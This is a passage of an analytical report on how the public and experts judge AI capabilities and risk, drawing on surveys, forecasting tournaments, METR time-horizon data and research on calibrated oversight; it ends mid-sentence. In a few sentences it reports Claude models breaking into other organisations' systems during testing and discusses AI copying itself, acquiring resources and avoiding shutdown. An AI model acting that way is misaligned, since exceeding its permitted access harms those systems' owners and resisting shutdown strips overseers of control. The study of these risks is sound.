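The way people rate AI's present abilities suggests that most have not dismissed it after seeing it fail. In November and December 2025, the polling firm YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, on behalf of Anthropic (2026), how well AI could do each of 14 workplace tasks today. For research, 75% said it was at least as good as humans. The lowest figure was 44%, for service and support, and some of the other 56% answered "don't know". The 31-point gap also suggests that people judge AI differently depending on the task.

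*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the public's expectations of AI with those of Anthropic's staff. According to Park's Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026, and 1,334 employees from all departments answered an internal poll that month. The questions covered eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents said when AI would be able to do each task as well as a skilled professional, regardless of whether employers would use it.

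The two groups gave similar answers about what AI could already do, but very different ones about 2030.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

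The second and third rows cover only adults with jobs, and the public's figure in the last row covers only those who use AI at work.

The public seems to differ from Anthropic's staff mainly in how fast it expects AI to improve. This is evidence against the claim that people write AI off after seeing its mistakes, because people who had done so should also disagree with the staff about what AI can do today.

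The last row of the table complicates this reading, because employees are far more likely than the public to say that AI saves them a lot of time. This fits Karpathy's point about technical work. A programmer and a care worker may agree that AI writes good emails but have very different experiences of it in their own jobs. When the researchers put people's answers into an economic model, the median implied US growth rate for 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for employees. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to that gap.

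The comparison has other weaknesses. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "not sure", depending on the question, and the researchers left these answers out of the percentages. The 39% who expect a Nobel-level discovery would therefore be between 31% and 34% of everyone asked. Employees could skip questions but had no "not sure" option. They also chose to work at an AI company, so they may have been optimistic about AI before they had any special experience of it. The public's expectations are also changing. The figure for a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% to 44% when Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September.

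### Worry rose early and stayed high

Most Americans do not seem relaxed about AI either. Pew Research Center's *Wave 195* (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Pew has asked this since 2021, with slightly different wording in the first survey.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
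| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| Summer 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Public concern about AI jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and has barely changed since. If AI's obvious failures had been keeping concern down, concern should have grown as newer models stopped making those mistakes. But many people may not have noticed the improvement, especially if they were still using old or free products.

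Pew's question also has no good option for someone who is neither concerned nor excited. Such a person might choose "equally", so the 37% could include some people who dismiss AI. A May 2026 Elon University poll gives a rough idea of how many people dismiss it. Rainie and Anderson (2026) report in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 16% of US adults expected AI never to affect them significantly, while 63% said it already had a major influence on their daily routine or would within five years.

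People's fears about work also suggest that they take AI's abilities seriously. In Pew's survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. People who think AI isn't very capable have little reason to expect job losses, unless they think employers will replace workers with software that does the job worse.

Many of the people who worry about AI also use it. In the Elon poll, 65% had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025, and most people described their own experience positively. Yet 69% thought AI would weaken the bonds between people. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, described this "dual sentiment" in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that people are willing to use AI for daily chores but remain concerned about its effect on society.

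Other polls also show a negative overall mood. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) cites an NBC News poll from March in which 57% of registered voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reports an October index based on more than 7,300 adults that put sentiment at 42 out of 100. People expected AI to help the economy grow without creating jobs.

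### Which dangers people may underrate

People can be very concerned about AI without worrying about its most severe dangers. In Anthropic's survey with YouGov, majorities worried about only three of the 20 possible harms listed: job loss (64%), dependence on AI for thinking (56%) and misinformation (52%). People also mentioned crime, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue".

The claim could therefore still be true of some risks and not others. Someone might worry a lot about unemployment but dismiss the idea that AI could escape human control because their chatbot cannot plan a holiday properly. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same people how capable they think AI is and how likely they think each harm is. Even then, researchers would need some idea of how large a risk is before they could say the public underrates it, and experts disagree widely about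 the risk of losing control of AI.

### People who think more of AI often worry less

In Anthropic's data, the people who use AI most are less worried, but the claim also implies that people who know AI's strengths should worry more than people who mainly see its weaknesses.

| | Use AI daily at work | Never use AI at work |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about job loss | 54% | 70% |
| Worried about dependence on AI | 46% | 62% |

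About 6% of Americans used AI daily both at work and at home. They worried less than the general public about every harm they were asked about, and were less likely to say that AI development should slow down or stop. But they were about as likely as the general public to want the government involved in developing and regulating AI (74% versus 71%).

Anthropic suggests that using AI may make people feel safer in their jobs by building their skills or by showing them its limits. The second explanation would partly support the claim, since people would be reassured by seeing AI fail. But the survey cannot show that using AI caused the difference. The heaviest users were younger and more often male, urban and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. People who fear AI may also avoid using it.

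In a study published in *AI & Society*, Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 scenarios in areas such as healthcare, art and warfare. Participants rated how likely each scenario was, how risky and useful it would be, and how they felt about it overall. Experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. Risk counted about half as much as benefit in the public's overall judgments, and about a third as much in the experts'.

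Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found large gaps between experts and the public in the United States too. There, 73% of experts were positive about AI's effects on jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%.

These comparisons don't show that believing in AI's abilities makes people less afraid. Experts differ from the public in income, job security and much else, and many chose to work on AI because they already liked it. But if believing in AI's abilities made people more afraid, and this explained most of the difference in opinion, the group with more faith in those abilities should be more worried.

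### Fearing something that seems overhyped

Older research on other technologies helps to explain how people can be unimpressed by AI and still fear it. In the late 1970s, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein began asking people to rate dozens of hazards, such as pesticides, X-rays and motor vehicles. They asked how risky each one was, how new it was, whether people could control it or had chosen to face it, and whether it could kill many people at once. This method became known as the psychometric approach to risk perception.

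Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes two main factors in how laypeople rate risks. "Dread" covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. "Unknown risk" covers those that are new, hard to observe and poorly understood. Laypeople rated a hazard as riskier the more dread it inspired, while experts' ratings mostly tracked how many people it killed each year. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the US League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, and experts ranked it 20th.

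Neither factor has much to do with how well a technology works. A person could think chatbots are mediocre and still dread AI because companies are putting it into schools and hospitals without asking, and because nobody seems able to explain how it works. Seeing AI fail could add to the dread. A system that solves a difficult problem and then makes an absurd mistake is hard to predict, and people tend to fear what they cannot predict or control. Unevenness might therefore increase concern, contrary to the claim.

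Attitudes to AI in healthcare fit this account. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Of the tasks in the survey, people were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims. Translation is hardly easier than processing a claim, but a refused claim can leave a patient with a large bill and no person to dispute it with. Most people wanted a human to review what AI did.

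Liking AI may explain why heavy users worry less about it. In *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (2000), Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. People who read that a technology had large benefits tended to rate its risks lower, although the text didn't mention risk. They seemed to judge both by how they felt about the technology. If people judge AI the same way, an impressive demonstration could make it seem safer, even when the ability it shows also makes it dangerous.

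### What experiments can add

Surveys cannot show whether seeing AI succeed or fail changes how dangerous people think it is. The experiments described in earlier sections come close to testing this, but they measured trust, expectations and willingness to use AI rather than perceived danger. Algorithmic transference, in which doubt about one system can spread to others, also concerns performance more than danger.

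Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more. People can therefore become more afraid of AI without using it or learning anything new about what it can do today.

Forecasts about AI may do little to change what people want from government. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang had Americans read that transformative AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The forecasts made little difference to support for policies such as retraining workers or a universal basic income. If people were complacent because they underestimate AI, telling them that powerful AI is close should have had a larger effect. However, participants may not have believed the forecasts,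 or may have doubted that those policies would help.

A direct test would randomly assign people to watch AI succeed at hard tasks, fail at easy ones, do both or do neither. It would then measure how capable they think AI is, how likely they think particular harms are and which policies they support. The study would need to be large, because the claim has two steps and each could weaken the effect. Suppose that watching failures lowers people's rating of AI's ability by 0.2 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of perceived ability changes concern by another 0.2. The effect on concern is then

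$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$$

standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8}{d}\right)^2$$

people in each group. For $d = 0.04$ that is 9,800, so an experiment with a few hundred participants would almost certainly find nothing. An effect this small would also mean that unevenness explains very little of why some people worry about AI and others don't.

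### Other reasons people disagree

People may also judge AI differently because they have unequal access to the best products. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports that more than 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users pay for a subscription, or about one in 18. Most often, people use chatbots to look up information, and few ever run a coding agent. Employees of AI companies also see new models weeks before the public does. But having a leading product does not convince everyone that AI can do most of their job. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, reported in The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, roughly half thought AI could do at least 30% of their tasks, and only 18% thought it could do 60% or more.

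News coverage can influence people who have never used AI. An Anthropic researcher resigned in 2026 and warned that AI could end humanity, and the warning drew 142 million views on X, according to *Behind the Curtain*. Videos of chatbots making silly mistakes also spread widely. Someone who sees both may think that AI is stupid and dangerous without testing either idea.

Distrust of AI companies may best explain why people would hold both opinions. Only 15% of Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts. A person who distrusts the companies will doubt both their boasts about what AI can do and their ability to control it. As Axios points out, a company that warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development can sound hypocritical or as if it is using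 fear to sell its products.

Job worries explain some of the concern too. People with postgraduate degrees, whose work overlaps more with what AI does, were nearly ten points more worried about job loss than people with a high-school education or less. SurveyMonkey (2026) also found that AI's effect on how secure workers feel in their jobs depends on how much they use it. But a threat to people's jobs could either raise or lower their estimates of AI's abilities. An illustrator who fears for their income may follow every advance closely, or may prefer to believe that AI art will never be any good.

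Party affiliation explains less of the variation in people's views on AI. In Anthropic's survey, 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans worried about job loss, and 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted the government involved in AI. These differences are small for American politics, but they could grow if the parties take opposing positions on AI regulation.

Several of these causes probably operate at once, and a survey taken at one time can rarely separate them. The following comparisons would separate them better.

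| Explanation | Comparison that would help separate it from unevenness |
|---|---|
| Access | Give randomly chosen people a leading paid product for several months. If access matters most, views should change in every occupation. If unevenness does, they should change most where AI is strongest, as in programming. |
| News | Record what people read and watch as well as how they use AI. If news matters most, users and non-users who follow the same news should have similar views. |
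| Distrust | Show everyone the same successes and failures, but vary whether they come from an AI company or an independent tester. Only distrust predicts that the source will matter. |
| Threatened jobs | Compare occupations that face similar job losses but in which AI makes more or fewer strange mistakes. |
| Politics | Follow the same people as party leaders change position. Politics predicts that views will change even when people's experience of AI does not. |

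Some researchers already survey the same people repeatedly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in February and March. By asking such a panel about recent experiences with AI, researchers could learn whether people become less worried after seeing AI fail, or whether people who were already less worried are more likely to use it.

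## How experts judge AI ability and risk

Experts know more than the public about how AI systems work, and many of them use the best models every day, yet they also misjudge uneven abilities. They have often expected machines to master everyday tasks sooner than they did, and in recent years many have expected difficult tasks to take longer than they did. Inexperience is therefore probably not the only cause of such misjudgments. Experts may make both errors because they judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for a person.

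### Easy for people, hard for machines

In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) blames such predictions partly on the belief that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard". People see, walk and chat without noticing how much their brains are doing, so they underestimate how hard it is to build a machine that does the same.

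Specialists also make the mistake of judging how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, suggested that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Researchers at Google DeepMind called the board game Go one of "the most challenging of domains". The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades is much harder for a machine, because it requires acting and a sense of what other people are thinking.

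Mitchell also describes the "first-step fallacy", in which people treat any impressive result on a narrow task as progress towards general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

Knowing about these fallacies isn't enough to predict which task machines will master next. Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the things that were hardest for machines, about a year and a half before ChatGPT came out.

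### Forecasts of AI milestones

Scored forecasts are a better test of judgment than anecdotes about failed predictions, which can be selective. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, including experts in fields such as AI or nuclear weapons and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their short-term forecasts with what had happened by 2025. Four questions were about AI milestones: scores on competition maths problems (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and questions about long texts (QuALITY), and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

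| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts gave the four actual outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did, but still thought them all unlikely. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general caution about technology does not explain these low estimates.

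Both groups gave the lowest probability to the Olympiad, which is probably the hardest of the four for people. That fits human projection, but language models in 2022 were also bad at maths, so forecasters may simply have expected slow progress from a low starting point. The same improvement in language models lay behind all four mistakes, so they should not be counted as separate.

More recent forecasts have also become outdated quickly. Many use METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey began, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster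 expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

Working on AI evaluation doesn't prevent such surprises. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon at 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra considered this guess much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, though that measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer, harder set of tasks. Cotra's January guess may have been fairly good after all, but the change of tasks makes the comparison loose.

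The time horizon also involves a form of human projection, because it measures how hard a task is for AI by how long it takes a person. Fithian (2026) checked this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An expert who treats every doubling of the time horizon as an equal gain in ability will be misled, even if every measurement is correct.

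### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also misjudge AI in work they have done for years. In a METR trial from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developers could use AI tools, then compared how long the tasks took.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

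This result is now out of date as a measure of what AI tools can do. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits.

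The true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged others, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. METR therefore considers the new data very weak evidence of how much AI's effect has grown.

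The developers seemed to have some idea of where AI would help. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the second trial and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. In the first trial, developers had been wrong even about whether AI helped on average. By contrast, people in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment judged ChatGPT's average performance in maths correctly but misjudged which problems it would fail. Experience of a task may help people see where AI is useful without helping them estimate how useful it is.

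By late 2026 METR was studying how fast AI research was accelerating across a whole company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted from the public version. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

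### Different readings of the same record

Experts who look at the same successes and failures can draw very different conclusions. In The Yale Review in June 2026, Mitchell sees AI's unhumanlike failures as a sign that benchmarks overstate its abilities. Mitchell also argues that forecasts about jobs are wrong partly because developers test models on separate tasks, while most jobs require someone to understand how tasks fit together and to adapt when things change.

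Mitchell cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. This is good evidence that AI's skill at reading scans does not determine whether radiologists are still needed. It is weaker evidence about the danger AI poses, because a criminal who wants a model to find software flaws does not need it to do a whole job.

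Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give more weight to how quickly organisations adopt AI than to what it can do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products. Each has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so they expect transformative effects to take decades. They use "normal" to include technologies with large effects, such as electricity.

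They argue that people can and should stay in control of AI without drastic policies, and that society should prepare for catastrophic risks mainly by becoming more resilient. They think drastic measures meant to control a superintelligence would make things worse if AI is normal. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Their argument is most reassuring about harms that depend on wide use. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not have prevented the incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems, because those happened during testing.

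Gebru and Bender are more dismissive in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, the Japanese edition of a September 2026 essay. They argue that the summer's hacking incidents mainly revealed poor security, that AI's mathematical results were less novel than they looked, and that talk of runaway models lets companies shift responsibility onto their products. The argument about responsibility holds however capable the models are, but the one about novelty does not fit the Navier–Stokes problem. An OpenAI system became the first to solve that problem in September, answering a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar Millennium Prize.

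Other experts extrapolate from AI's best results, and their forecasts depend heavily on which results they choose. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because real assignments are messier than test tasks, but one this large could change a forecast by years.

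### From mathematics to AI research

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews leading AI researchers, changed his mind about the future of AI largely because of mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

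Patel recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they could win gold at the Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks models will make similar progress in AI research, because it also has many goals that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Better research would produce models that are better at everything. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it proved useful for far more.

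The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has begun to automate proof but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel largely accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and care little about theory for its own sake. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he also discusses Cindy Wu's objection that the hard part is choosing a measure of progress that a model cannot game. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen.

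Patel's inference differs from human projection because he accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can't be his video editor. His inference is based on a similarity between mathematics and AI research, which is a sounder basis for a prediction, provided that the two are alike in the ways that matter.

The evidence so far is mixed. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described its agents' performance in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Code is relatively easy to check, so ease of checking alone does not seem to guarantee success.

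Models also struggled when METR tested their judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on how much of the research they hold up. If AI makes a share $s$ of the work $k$ times faster and the rest stays the same, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

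$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

If AI makes 80% of research work 10 times faster ($s = 0.8$, $k = 10$), research as a whole goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, research could go at most 5 times faster. Patel imagines one year with as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. A sixfold speedup would require AI to accelerate more than 83% of the work, or researchers to find ways of doing without the rest.

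Inferring ability in the natural sciences from success in mathematics is harder to justify. The physicist Adam Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, calls the mathematical results an achievement "full stop" but doubts that AI will soon "solve physics" or cure cancer. He points out that people gave the systems the problems and the history of work on them. A proof is also finished once a checker accepts it, while a theory in physics or a new drug still has to pass experimental tests.

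Experts who are impressed by the same results can still give very different forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on 27 November. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But he disagrees with Kokotajlo about whether better AI could keep improving itself many times over with a fixed supply of computing power and data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for such a feedback loop to give it a high probability.

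| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Expert panel | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
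| Superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 |

The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, so they predate the Navier–Stokes result. The dates also assume that the milestone happens before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. That implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. To reach the milestone, AI must do better on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. One lasting weakness could therefore delay it for years after AI had taken over much of AI research.

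Most of the panel changed their minds less sharply than Patel. The institute asked participants about AI's impact by 2040, then repeated the question nine months later. On a ten-level scale, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, where level 8 means an impact comparable to that of electricity.

### The launch of GPT-5

A disappointing product can affect expert and official opinion, just as a triumph can. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 underwhelmed many people who had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Within days David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the leading models were clustering around similar performance instead of one model improving itself and leaving the others behind. The newsletter *Transformer* warned that the worst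 result of the launch might be the "false sense of security" it gave people like Sacks.

METR's measurements did not show a slowdown. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed a horizon at 50% success of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous record holder, Grok 4, and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's earlier model o3. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps. This gave reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts, but not to expect AI progress to stall.

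At that pace, the best horizon should have reached about 5.8 hours six months after GPT-5's launch. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, so anyone who had taken GPT-5 as a sign of stagnation soon turned out to be wrong. The margin of error is wide enough, though, that Opus 4.6 could have been on trend.

The GPT-5 launch may not have changed anyone's mind. Sacks was already hostile to warnings of catastrophe, so he may have used GPT-5 to support that view. His argument was also about competition and the pace of progress, not about silly mistakes. Kokotajlo and two colleagues, forecasters without Sacks's political stake, pushed back their expected dates for human-level AI during 2025, and in 2026 Kokotajlo was among those who brought them forward again.

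### Why experts disagree about danger

Experts can agree about what AI can do and still disagree about how dangerous it is. The organisers of the 2022 tournament had hoped that experts and superforecasters would persuade one another if they debated in teams for prizes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the two groups did not converge. By 2025, the accuracy of participants' short-term forecasts had almost no correlation with how much risk they expected by 2100.

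In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran another study with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a similarly drastic loss) by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other, although both thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all relevant tasks by 2100.

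Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or one percentage point out of twenty. If the dispute came mainly from misreading AI's present abilities, evidence about those abilities should close much more of the gap.

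The two groups were closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things might go wrong and what form the harm would take. The study had only 22 participants, too few to show how common each view is among experts.

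Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they broadly saw AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that people may not be able to control. Someone could hold either view of the same very capable system. Only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts. Some may have been unconcerned because they did not know the arguments, but others may never have studied them because they already found the danger implausible.

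## Oversight that matches trust to the task

Organisations that use AI have to decide how to oversee it before experts agree on how dangerous it is. A hospital, for example, has to decide now which of a system's outputs a doctor should check. Calibrated oversight means checking more where a system is weak or its errors could do serious harm, and less elsewhere.

The error rate alone does not settle whether to check. Checking an output is worthwhile when

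$$e \times d \times L > c$$

where $e$ is the chance that the output is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the check catches the error, $L$ is the cost of an uncaught error and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose a system makes mistakes in 5% of invoices and 45% of contracts, and a one-minute check catches 80% of mistakes. If an uncaught mistake wastes ten minutes, the check saves an average of 3.6 minutes on a contract but only 0.4 on an invoice, so only the contracts are worth checking. If a mistake wastes 100 minutes, both are. Someone who cannot recognise a mistake gains nothing by checking either.

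### Trust, reliance and calibration

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is an act, such as leaving an autopilot switched on. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do.

The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted automation too much. The ship's navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators had too little trust and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

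People do not always rely on AI systems they trust. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) points out that a worker may consider an AI agent highly accurate and still do a task personally because the stakes are high or the work is meaningful to them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who expressed more willingness to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so stated willingness explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

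Questionnaire answers can even suggest the opposite of how people behave. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency noticed 53% of an automated system's failures, while low scorers noticed 19%. An employer who wants to know whether staff oversee a system well should therefore record which outputs they accept and reject, and not just ask how much they trust it.

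### Why being right on average is not enough

A person can have an accurate overall opinion of a system and gain nothing from that opinion. Suppose a job consists of two equally common tasks, and the AI is much better at one than at the other.

| Who does the work | Right on task A | Right on task B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does both | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Person does both | 75% | 75% | 75% |
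| AI does A, person does B | 95% | 75% | 85% |

The AI and the person are each right 75% of the time overall, so someone who knows only these averages has no reason to prefer either. Always using the AI, never using it and choosing between them by coin toss all give 75% accuracy. Only someone who knows how accurate the AI is on each task can reach 85%.

A belief about an AI's accuracy can be wrong on average and still be more useful than one that is right on average. For example, someone who thinks an AI is right 90% of the time on task A and 70% on task B may overestimate its overall accuracy but still assign both tasks correctly. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that varies with a system's individual functions. In Dreyfuss and Raux's study, people who predicted ChatGPT's maths results judged its average performance well but showed little functional specificity.

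Knowing the profile does not always change who should do the work. If the AI were right 80% of the time on task B, it should do both tasks, and someone who knew only its average accuracy would conclude the same. The profile would then matter only for deciding what to check.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

A researcher who counts how often people follow correct advice will overstate their judgment, because some of them would have given the same answer anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. They ignore the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

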